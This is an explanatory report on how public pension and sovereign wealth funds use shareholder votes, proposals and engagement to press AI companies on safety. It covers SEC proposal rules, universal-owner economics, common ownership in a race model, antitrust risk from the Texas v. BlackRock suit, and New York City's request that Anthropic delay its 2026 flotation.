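# Shareholder voting and stewardship by public funds on AI safety

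## How a public fund's shares give it influence over a company

Public funds are pension funds for public employees and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money on behalf of its citizens. They own shares in most of the listed companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those shares let them vote at a company's annual meeting and put proposals to the other shareholders, and management will usually meet with a fund that has a large holding. Investors call the use of these rights stewardship. Public funds have used it for decades to influence companies on issues such as executive pay, board independence and, more recently, climate change, and some now use it on AI.

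People disagree about whether public funds should press AI companies on safety. Supporters argue that a fund large enough to own a slice of nearly the whole market (a "universal owner") loses money on its other holdings when one company causes an accident, and that its members have to live with the accident too. The fund already has the votes, so using them costs little. Opponents answer that the people who run a fund have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to manage the money prudently and loyally for those it belongs to, and that safety campaigns may serve officials' politics better than members' pensions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), critics of shareholder proposals in general similarly complain that many pursue social and political agendas unrelated to shareholder value and are a costly distraction for management. There are also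 practical doubts, since fund staff know far less about AI than the companies do, a typical stake is around 1 percent, and an unlisted or foreign rival might take up whatever work a listed company gave up.

### What the funds own

A fund that follows the stock market can hardly avoid investing in AI, whatever its trustees think of the technology. Seven companies make up roughly 20 percent of the MSCI World, a standard index of companies in developed countries (Caldecott 2026, *What do investors believe about AI?*), so a pension fund that tracks the index has about a fifth of its stock holdings in them. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and the other five (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI) build their own AI models.

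The largest public fund is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global. Despite its name, it is a sovereign wealth fund that invests the state's oil and gas revenue, and it invests only abroad. *The fund* (2017), a web page that the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, keeps current, lists holdings at 30 June 2026 that include 612 billion kroner in Nvidia, 499 billion in Alphabet, 347 billion in Microsoft, 315 billion in Amazon, 232 billion in Broadcom and 169 billion in Meta. These six holdings, which exclude SpaceXAI, total 2,174 billion kroner, or about 13 percent of the 16,358 billion kroner of equities reported in the manager's *The investments* (2026).

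Norway's wealth fund, the world's largest single investor in shares, owned 1.28 percent of Nvidia (worth $62 billion), 1.17 percent of Alphabet ($50 billion) and 1.27 percent of Microsoft ($35 billion), according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). That gives it little more than one vote in a hundred at Nvidia or Microsoft, and it has even less influence at a company with dual-class shares, where the founders' stock carries extra votes. To get anything done against a board's wishes, the fund needs other shareholders' support.

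### What a share entitles its holder to

A share gives its owner part of any dividend and, normally, a vote, but no right to run the company. American state law gives that power to the board of directors, which delegates daily decisions to executives. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few other matters, including mergers, executive pay and changes to the company's charter. Few shareholders attend shareholder meetings. The company sends them proxy cards, which they can use to authorise someone else to vote as they instruct, and the result is usually clear before the meeting opens.

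Management puts most of the items on the ballot, including the election of directors, executive pay, the choice of auditor and changes to the company's capital. Shareholders propose the rest. In the first half of 2025, Norway's fund voted on 87,399 items at 7,936 meetings, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025). Nearly four in ten concerned directors, and the fund opposed the board on 5 percent of all items. Whether a company should release an AI model is not a standard item, so the subject reaches the ballot through a shareholder proposal or, indirectly, through the election of directors.

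Because of that division of powers, most American shareholder proposals do not bind the board. If shareholders could order the board to take a particular step, they would be managing the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, concluded long ago that proposals worded as orders are generally improper under state law, so shareholders word them as requests. The Congressional Research Service cites some estimates that about 98 percent of proposals in a typical season are advisory. The main exception is a proposal to amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules.

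In Japan and Australia, shareholders can file only binding proposals, usually as changes to the company's constitution. Norges Bank Investment Management explains that it may reject a reasonable request because a company's constitution is the wrong place for it. An advisory vote lets an investor support the aim of a proposal without changing the company's constitution.

Boards that heed shareholder votes they may lawfully ignore do so mostly because the same shareholders elect the directors. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, pension funds campaigned against directors who had disregarded proposals with majority support, and the largest proxy adviser, a firm that recommends to investors how to vote, adopted a similar policy. The Congressional Research Service describes a study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, which found that the rate at which companies carried them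 out nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40 percent. The pressure had an effect, but companies still left many winning proposals undone. Those proposals also mostly concerned matters such as takeover defences, where boards had less at stake than in the timing of their main product.

Voting against directors also has limits. Under the traditional plurality rule, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. By 2017, nearly 90 percent of S&P 500 companies had switched to a majority standard, which makes a large protest vote harder to ignore.

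### Who casts the vote

A pension fund owes benefits to particular people, such as teachers or police officers, and its trustees, who often include elected officials, are legally accountable to them. American public pension funds became the leading institutional sponsors of shareholder proposals in the mid-1980s. A sovereign wealth fund belongs to the state and usually has no members with a personal claim to payment. In Norway, parliament sets the legal framework, the finance ministry has formal responsibility for the fund, and the central bank holds the investments in its own name. The bank's investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management, runs the fund and casts its votes.

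Outside asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard invest other people's money, including that of public funds. When a manager holds the shares, the form of the holding decides who votes:

- In a separate account the shares belong to the pension fund, which can vote them itself or hand the job to the manager by contract.
- In a pooled fund, such as an index fund with many investors, the pension fund owns units of the pool and the manager normally votes. Some large managers now let clients choose among voting policies.
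- In a venture capital fund, which buys into companies before they list, the venture firm exercises whatever rights the stake carries.

The third arrangement matters for AI because several leading developers grew large while still private. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, going public. Such a gain does not by itself give a plan a vote.

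Since 2003 the SEC has required investment advisers to adopt policies reasonably designed to ensure that they vote in their clients' best interests, and to say how they handle conflicts of interest. The SEC had commercial conflicts in mind, such as when a manager sells retirement plans to a company and so may not want to oppose its board. Mutual funds rarely file shareholder proposals, but they hold enough votes to decide many of them. So even if a pension board adopts a firm policy on AI, an outside manager can vote shares bought with its members' money against that policy, unless the board kept the voting rights.

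### Four kinds of request

A fund might make four kinds of requests of an AI company, ranging roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

Disclosure means the company publishes information such as its safety policy, test results or a record of incidents. Board oversight means directors take defined responsibility for AI risk, perhaps through a committee with the power to hold back a product. Independent testing means people outside the company's control examine its models and report what they find. Limits on development or release are commitments not to train, sell or deploy a system until it meets some condition.

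Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer questions that an investor could put to a company. Who inside the company can stop the training or release of a system, rather than only recommend a stop? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? At most AI laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A company that answers these questions discloses how it makes decisions, but it accepts a limit on those decisions when it gives a supervisor the authority to halt a release.

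A useful standard for a company's answer is that it names a decision-maker, gives a date and a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that the company has used or tested, or admits that it has done neither. A company can answer a request for "a report on AI risk" with twenty pages of reassurance, but that is much harder to do when the fund asks how many release decisions changed after an internal challenge.

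Investors agree most readily on the milder requests. In October 2026 a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets set out its expectations of companies on AI, all of which concern disclosure or oversight: published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation, and assessments of impact. Caldecott welcomes the statement but notes that it takes no position on the questions that divide investors. His list of fifteen such questions includes whether developers should submit to independent audit and whether anyone should slow progress at all.

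Voting policies have a similar effect. Norges Bank Investment Management judges each shareholder proposal by how much the issue matters to the company, how prescriptive the wording is and what the company has already done, and it is wary of rigid demands that encroach on the board's responsibility for strategy. A limit on release closely fits that description, but it is also the only one of the four that would by itself keep a dangerous model off the market.

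### One request, from letter to sale

A pension fund that wants an AI company to let outside testers examine each new model before release can begin by sending the company a letter. The letter takes a few hours of staff time to write, and the company's reply may be no more than a paragraph from its investor-relations office.

A meeting takes more effort from both sides. The company gives up an executive's or director's time, and the fund needs someone who can tell a serious account of model testing from a vague one. Even the largest funds have to choose which companies to meet. Norway's fund held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025, fewer than one in five of the 7,201 in which it owned shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Long-term value*. The fund gives priority to its largest investments, which plainly include the big AI companies, and to cases where risks or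 opportunities look heightened.

If the talks fail, the fund can go public by releasing its letter or announcing how it will vote. Norway's fund publishes its voting intentions five days before a meeting where practicable, and gives its reasons when it opposes the board. Once a fund goes public, the company has to answer questions from the press and other shareholders. But the fund loses some goodwill, the next private meeting may be less frank, and politicians who think the fund should stay out of the matter take notice.

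The next step is a formal proposal. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, which are small sums for a public fund. The proposal and its supporting statement can total up to 500 words and must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy mailing. The fund must also offer times to meet and send someone to present the proposal. The fund's costs are mostly staff and legal time. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports that the SEC's estimate of the cost to the company works out at roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, who campaigns for shareholder rights, objects that the agency put no dollar value on the benefits.

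Many proposals never reach a vote because the company and the shareholder who filed the proposal settle. For example, the company might offer outside testers access to its next model, and the fund would withdraw its proposal in return. Proponents withdrew 49 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2021, a record, and the share has since fallen. The terms of these settlements often stay private and nobody keeps a central list, so counting votes misses part of what filing proposals achieves.

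The company may also refuse to put the proposal on the ballot. Until recently, it would usually ask SEC staff first whether they objected. In November 2025, the staff stopped giving substantive answers to most such requests for the coming season and said they would not object if a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion. One institutional investor's *Responsible Investments Report 2025* (2026) describes the effect on a proposal the investor had co-filed at Amazon on workers' freedom of association. In January 2026, Amazon told the filers that it would leave the proposal off the ballot.

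This step may soon become much harder. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's powers and has held back the development of state law. The SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, denies any attempt to silence shareholders and says that states should decide which proposals belong on a ballot. Comments closed on 20 November, and McRitchie expects that a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Without the rule, a fund would depend on state law and on bylaws that boards can often change alone, or would have to pay for its own mailing to shareholders. The number of sustainability proposals had already halved in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's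 *Government Pension Fund Global* (2026).

A fund can vote against a director without filing anything or getting permission. It votes on directors anyway, so the only extra work is deciding whom to hold responsible, though opposing a director also strains relations with the board. A large protest vote embarrasses the company even if the director keeps the seat. Norway's fund escalates to such votes when talks have disappointed it or something specific has gone badly wrong. In the first half of 2025, it identified 182 companies with heightened risks of sustainability failings and voted against directors or boards at 24 of them, 21 over climate and three over social risks. These votes are imprecise, since a company cannot tell from a vote against a committee chair which test it should have run. But if Rule 14a-8 is eliminated, they may be the main way left to raise AI safety on an American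 ballot.

Finally, the fund can sell its shares. It then pays trading costs and risks falling behind the market if the shares keep rising. That risk is considerable for a fund that follows an index, because Nvidia alone makes up nearly 4 percent of the Norwegian fund's equities and the finance ministry limits how far the fund may deviate from its benchmark. The company loses no cash when one investor sells to another. The sale hurts it only if the price falls or other investors also sell, and it no longer has to answer the fund as a shareholder.

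## Owners of every rival firm: the universal-owner argument and Texas's suit against BlackRock

A pension fund that sells its AI shares still owns the banks, insurers and power companies that a serious AI accident would damage. The universal-owner argument is based on that exposure, which an investor who owns only one company does not have.

Writers on corporate governance began discussing the idea in the 1990s, with pension funds in mind. Robert Monks and Nell Minow wrote in 1996 that a pension fund can care about pollution and retraining, concerns that the owner of a single company would reject as a handicap against competitors. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), sketched an agenda in which such owners help shape public policy. Some public funds adopted the idea. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, recalls that in 2017 the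 head of Japan's government pension fund attributed its returns mainly to the performance of the whole market, and planned to hire social and environmental experts to try to improve that performance.

### What a safety measure is worth to an owner of the whole market

In *Systematic Stewardship*, the Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2022) bases the argument on standard investment theory. Investors can remove most company-specific risk by holding many companies, but they cannot diversify away systematic risk, which affects the whole market. An index fund therefore gains little from making one company better run. If Burger King improves its restaurants, much of the extra profit comes at the expense of McDonald's, which the fund also owns. Gordon concludes that such a fund should focus its limited stewardship effort on dangers to the whole economy, and proposes climate change, financial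 crises and, more tentatively, social instability.

One company can cause a financial crisis, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008, but no single company's emissions could cause a climate shock. Gordon concedes that a vote at one company is less closely tied to the whole market for climate risk than for financial risk. AI could do harm in both ways. A slow loss of trust in information would come from many developers, but one developer could cause a crisis more like Lehman's by releasing a model that helps attackers disable payment systems. The universal-owner argument is strongest for accidents that a single company can cause and its board can prevent.

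*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) argues that diversified investors should rationally count the harm that one holding does to the others. Condon's example, as Gordon summarises it, is ExxonMobil, whose products account for about 1 percent of global carbon emissions. Using an economic model that links emissions to world output, Condon showed that a diversified investor could gain from a massive cut in Exxon's production even if Exxon's value fell sharply. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors at New York University, objected that other producers, including state-owned ones, might pump the oil instead. The same objection applies to AI. If a listed company delays a model and a private or foreign rival releases its own, the investor bears the cost of the delay and gets little safety in return.

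Coffee, in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, states the general condition: the portfolio must include the likely winners and losers from a policy, and the gains must exceed the losses. For AI, let w be the share of the portfolio in AI companies. A safety measure costs those companies a fraction c of their value and saves the other holdings a fraction b of theirs. The owner comes out ahead when

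b(1 − w) > cw

Suppose AI companies make up a fifth of the portfolio (w = 0.2), roughly the weight of the seven big AI-related companies in the MSCI World index. Suppose also, for illustration, that a measure costs them 2 percent of their value and saves the other companies 0.6 percent of theirs. The saving is 0.6 percent of four-fifths, or 0.48 percent of the portfolio, and the cost is 2 percent of one-fifth, or 0.40 percent, so the owner gains 0.08 percent. A shareholder with only AI stocks would lose 2 percent and vote against the measure.

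The gain disappears once AI companies exceed b/(b + c) of the portfolio, which is about 23 percent with these numbers. At 30 percent, the same measure costs the owner 0.18 percent. So when AI shares outperform the market, index investors have less financial reason to restrain AI companies, even if the danger has not changed. A fund with less in AI has more reason to restrain them. Norway's wealth fund, with about 13 percent of its equities in six of the seven companies, would gain 0.26 percent, or about 43 billion kroner.

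The weak point is b, the cut in the probability of an accident multiplied by the share of other companies' value that the accident would destroy. Nobody can measure it well. For example, b is 0.6 percent if the measure cuts the chance of a 30 percent crash by two percentage points. If the true cut is one point, b is 0.3 percent and the owner loses 0.16 percent of the portfolio. No forecaster can reliably tell a one-point cut from a two-point cut for an event that has never happened.

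Much of the rest of the portfolio also consists of companies that buy AI, and they lose something if better models reach them later. That loss reduces b and could make it negative. Caldecott sorts investors' beliefs about AI into seven types, and investors of different types would disagree even about whether b is positive or negative. "Safety first" investors fear catastrophe above all, while "growth first" investors fear moving too slowly. Inexpensive measures are easier to justify under this uncertainty than long delays. If outside testing costs AI companies 0.2 percent of their value, it pays for itself if it saves the other holdings at least 0.05 percent of theirs.

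### What the portfolio leaves out

Tallarita expects index managers to do little of what the theory predicts on climate change. Many companies are private or have a dominant owner who can ignore other shareholders. Companies where insiders own more than 5 percent of the shares make up two-thirds, by weight, of 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Shareholders face the same problem in AI, where Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of its general shareholder vote.

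Tallarita adds that investors discount the distant future more steeply than society should. An owner of 1 percent of the world economy would pay $809 million in 2023 for a market-wide benefit of $1 trillion in 2150 if it discounted at 2 percent a year. At 7 percent, closer to the stock market's usual rate, it would pay about $2 million. This objection is much weaker if the danger from AI is near. For the same benefit ten years away, the owner would pay $8.2 billion at 2 percent and $5.1 billion at 7 percent.

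A manager such as BlackRock also runs hundreds of funds, some of which mostly hold companies that a given measure would hurt. Tallarita estimates that many of the index funds with the largest Exxon holdings would lose money on a climate measure that benefited the market as a whole. A public fund usually invests for one group of beneficiaries, so it largely avoids that conflict.

The universal-owner argument still has the problem that a portfolio leaves out people. Harm to households, small firms and poor countries hardly shows up in share prices. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's population, but Tallarita found that they supply only 8 percent of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

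For a catastrophe the gap is much wider, because a fund cannot lose more than its whole portfolio. Suppose a measure removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would make every share worthless. Removing that risk is worth 0.1 percent of the portfolio to the fund, whether the event would kill everyone or only bankrupt every company. If a fifth of the portfolio is in AI companies, the fund should reject the measure if it costs those companies more than 0.5 percent of their value. Few members would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed to avoid a loss of that size. Gordon, who is wary of grand claims for universal owners, likewise notes that the people for whom a portfolio is held have interests apart from it. Fiduciary law determines whether trustees may consider those interests.

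Other scholars doubt the financial case. Fisch (2020), commenting on Gordon's work, asked whether investors already earn higher returns for bearing systematic risk, in which case reducing the risk might also reduce their returns. Today's owner would probably still gain, because investors would pay more for a safer market, though later buyers would earn less. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, argues that practical frictions make a net gain unlikely and that diversified investors have other ways to deal with such harms.

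Kahan and Rock also object that corporate law puts the value of the individual company first. Gordon (2023) replies, in an article that shares the main title *Systematic Stewardship* with his earlier one, that law and practice have already moved towards considering the whole portfolio. In the earlier article, he distinguishes shareholders from directors. A shareholder without control may vote as it likes, even for a step that would lower the company's own value. Directors have duties to the company, although courts give their business judgment wide latitude. An AI company's board could more safely agree to a delay if it could point to a benefit for the company itself, such as less exposure to lawsuits.

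### When shared owners soften competition

An investor that owns the whole market has reason to dislike accidents, but it may also have reason to dislike competition, because it tends to lose when two companies it owns cut prices to win each other's customers. The overlap in ownership is large. ProMarket (2022) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together are the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies.

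Economists model common ownership by assuming that a company's managers look after their shareholders' whole portfolios. Company A then maximises

own profit + λ × rival's profit

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the rival's profit. At λ = 0 the companies compete as usual, and at λ = 1 they behave like one company. To find λ, take each shareholder of A and multiply its control over A by its stake in rival B. Add up the results, then divide by the same sum with stakes in A in place of stakes in B.

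Suppose three fund managers each own 7 percent of A and 7 percent of B, and everyone else's holding is tiny. The formula gives λ = 1. This result comes from only 21 percent of the shares and depends on assuming that small investors have no influence. If A also has a founder who holds 13 percent of its shares, 60 percent of its votes and none of B, A's weight on B's profit falls to about 0.08. The theory therefore predicts much less effect at founder-controlled companies such as Meta than at Microsoft. For large American companies as a whole, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated in 2021 that the average weight rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. Their figures describe the incentives that ownership creates and do not show whether managers act on them.

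In the best-known test, *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared fares on US airline routes between 2001 and 2014 as the overlap among the airlines' owners changed. They measured the overlap by adding a term to the usual index of market concentration. The term combines each airline's market share with the weights described above. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Because ownership might have changed in response to a route's prospects, they also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which was unrelated to any particular route. Fares rose more on routes where the merger increased the overlap more.

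Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the finding in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They separated the parts of the measure and found that its correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership and control. The results also depended on how one treats airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little say. Pauline Kennedy, Daniel O'Brien and colleagues (2017) estimated a model of airline demand and costs on fare data and found no evidence that common ownership raised prices. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that ordinary competition explained prices better than common ownership did. Altiorem's *Externalities and the common owner*, a summary of Condon's article, treats the price effect as established, which is more than this evidence supports.

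### A race between two AI companies

Softer competition could help in AI if competition leads companies to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

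"Racing to the Precipice" found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds its AI safely, ranging from zero, where losing is as good as winning, to full enmity, where it is as bad as a disaster. Shared ownership would lower enmity, since the loser's shareholders would collect part of the winner's profits.

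In a two-company version, the leader has a capability advantage of 0.25 and chooses its safety level first. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.25 below the leader's. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. If the companies have separate owners, the follower gets nothing from staying behind, so it overtakes whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.25. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster.

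Now suppose the companies share enough owners that the follower's managers count half of the leader's winnings as their own (λ = 0.5). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can expect 0.25 from staying behind (half of 0.5) and no more than 0.25 from overtaking (0.5 minus 0.25). It has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. At λ = 0.75, the leader can choose full safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

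The same weight on the other company's profit also raises prices. Suppose both companies sell an identical AI service that costs nothing to run. Customers would take 100 units if it were free, and one unit fewer for every dollar on the price. Each company decides how much to supply, and it supplies less the more weight it puts on the other's profit.

| Weight on rival's profit (λ) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Price of the service |
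|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% | $33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | $43 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0% | $47 |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effects follows from the model. Shareholders gain from both effects, while the public gets more safety but pays higher prices. The safety effect also requires every serious competitor to have the same owners. If a third company, private or state-backed, is nearly as capable and has different owners, it gains nothing by staying behind, and the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

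AI companies also own shares in one another directly. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that after the flotation Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, in shares without a general vote. Other corporate investors included Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom. A stake can affect its owner's incentives even without a vote. Google keeps about 13 cents of each dollar that Anthropic earns for its shareholders, a weight of 0.13. If Google were the follower in the example, that would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.25 to 0.29. Google also profits when Anthropic grows faster, because it sells Anthropic computing capacity, and this gives it a reason to favour speed. Several of the other shareholders or their partners sell Anthropic capacity too.

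Nobody appears to have measured common ownership among AI developers and tested its effect on their prices or their safety work. Any such study would have few companies to compare, and several of the most important are private or only recently went public.

### Texas takes the owners to court

In 2021, Texas barred state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*). On 27 November 2024, it led a coalition of eleven states in suing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court over their shares in coal producers, eight listed companies according to Farah (2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*).

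The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* sets out the states' theory of harm. The states allege that the three managers bought large stakes in competing coal companies, joined investor groups on climate change, chiefly the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative and Climate Action 100+, and pressed the companies through votes and meetings to produce less. Output fell and prices rose, according to the states. They relied on two federal statutes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares in ways that may substantially lessen competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade.

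Condon expects the polluting company to lose value so that the rest of the portfolio can gain, whereas in the states' account scarcer coal sells for more and the buyers of coal and electricity pay. The same index funds own shares in many of those buyers, so a universal owner would not obviously profit from the alleged scheme. Gordon anticipated the common-ownership objection in 2022 and answered that avoiding an economy-wide disaster benefits consumers as well as shareholders. That is a good economic reply, but it does not help much in a case about the price of coal between 2019 and 2022.

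In May 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement of interest, which Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* describes as support for the states. At a hearing in June, Judge Jeremy Kernodle wondered whether pressing companies for more detailed climate disclosures was enough to sustain the case. On 1 August 2025 he let most of it proceed. He treated the managers' membership of the climate groups, their public commitments and their votes against coal directors over poor climate disclosure as plausible evidence that they had used their shares to cut output. He also declined, at that stage, to apply the Clayton Act's exemption for passive investors.

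The ruling decided whether the states could sue, and it assumed their allegations were true. According to ESG Today, Kernodle acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, called the circumstantial case a close call and warned that they might fail to prove it. BlackRock told the court that coal output fell because power stations had been buying less coal for years. It also called the idea that coal companies had conspired with their own shareholders to produce less "absurd", in a statement reproduced by the law firm Berman Tabacco.

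Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law, paid $29.5 million and accepted five years of "Passivity Commitments" for its American funds. Vanguard may not press a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions, or threaten to sell shares to make a company act. It also had to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large UN-supported investor network, and stay out of groups that push for output or emissions targets.

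These terms apply beyond climate, so a pension fund that owns AI companies through a Vanguard fund now has a manager that cannot threaten to sell shares over any issue. The settlement leaves some room for the universal-owner argument, because Vanguard must seek the best long-term returns for each fund's investors, and investors in a whole-market fund could benefit from fewer AI accidents. Vanguard is unlikely to test that argument so soon after paying to end a lawsuit.

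BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the suit. In March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out claims on behalf of electricity buyers, arguing that such buyers are too far removed from the coal market. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska seek damages for indirect purchasers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). BlackRock and State Street were still pressing the motion in May. No court has found that any of the three managers broke antitrust law.

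### If funds jointly ask AI companies to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training.

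Funds can quote these statements to boards, because in them the companies' own leaders describe the problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. If the same twenty funds own Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, they could also try to arrange the coordination themselves by asking all three to wait together. But of all the requests a fund could make, that one most resembles the coal case, because the funds would be jointly asking competitors to put less of a product on the market.

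A good motive would not necessarily protect the funds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Funds would do better to argue that a measure, such as a common testing standard, improves the product and leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

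Courts have reached different results in recent antitrust cases over fossil fuels. A federal judge in New Mexico let the core of a suit proceed against shale oil producers accused of conspiring to slow production and raise prices, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*. Another judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay renewable energy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*. An agreement among AI companies to postpone their next models looks more like the shale case. Investors who carried assurances from one company to another would risk becoming parties to that agreement.

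Asking only for information lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the judge counted aligned votes on disclosure as a sign of coordination. The states had also alleged that the managers wanted coal companies to reveal their future output, which can help competitors restrict supply together. Competitors would find it hard to use an AI company's past test results and incident reports that way. They could more easily use its release dates and planned purchases of computing power, but investors making a joint request have little need for those. The $11 trillion investor coalition's requests on AI were of the safer kind.

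Funds risk SEC investigations as well as antitrust suits. On 7 October 2026 the SEC reported on Climate Action 100+ and its part in the 2021 contest over ExxonMobil's board. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reports that the SEC brought no charges but told large shareholders to understand their obligations before the 2027 annual meeting season. The investigation covered state pension funds as well as the largest asset managers, according to *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026).

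An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can file a short form, Schedule 13G, if it does not seek to influence control. Otherwise, it must disclose much more. Almazora (2026), in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*, interprets the report as a warning that passive managers could lose the short form. A public fund with 1 percent normally makes neither filing. But the law adds together the holdings of investors who act as a group, so six such funds that agreed on how to vote at an AI company could exceed the 5 percent threshold.

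Political pressure has already shrunk the climate coalitions. ESG Dive reports that more than 70 investors left Climate Action 100+ after Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee began investigating it. In *Climate Control*, the committee's majority accused the group of collusion and singled out CalPERS, the California public pension fund that co-founded it. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) answered that the investors were protecting their portfolios' long-term value and that words like "cartel" made little sense. The accusation can harm a public fund even if no court accepts it, because the fund's trustees answer to politicians.

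Funds can lower their antitrust risk by deciding separately. Gordon, writing before the Texas suit, argued that managers who each make their own judgment about systematic risk do not act in concert. A fund can publish its own policy on AI testing, write its own letters and vote as the policy requires, even if forty others do the same. After Kernodle's ruling, a fund would be wise to record its own reasons and avoid joint pledges on what companies will build or when. Acting separately gives up some influence, since a fund with 1 percent of the votes needs allies.

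On pacing, the funds could appeal to the government, as the employees did. Asking three companies to wait together may be legally risky for the funds, but they could ask Congress to require the wait, because American antitrust law generally protects people who jointly ask for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition. A law would also bind private developers whose shares no public fund owns.

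## Anthropic's 2026 flotation and New York City's pension funds

On 14 October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic, then a private company, to put off selling shares to the public. The comptroller is the city's elected chief financial officer and oversees the investments of five pension funds for teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers. The funds had $330 billion at the end of August and provide retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people. Anthropic opened talks with Levine and went ahead with the sale. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

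### What Levine asked for

Levine wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked the company to pause the flotation until it had resolved concerns over governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). He told CNBC that Anthropic had raised these concerns itself and that he wanted a full and transparent answer to them (reported in 华尔街见闻, *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*). He also wanted governance to match the risks of AI escaping human control or people misusing it (金融界, *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO*, 2026).

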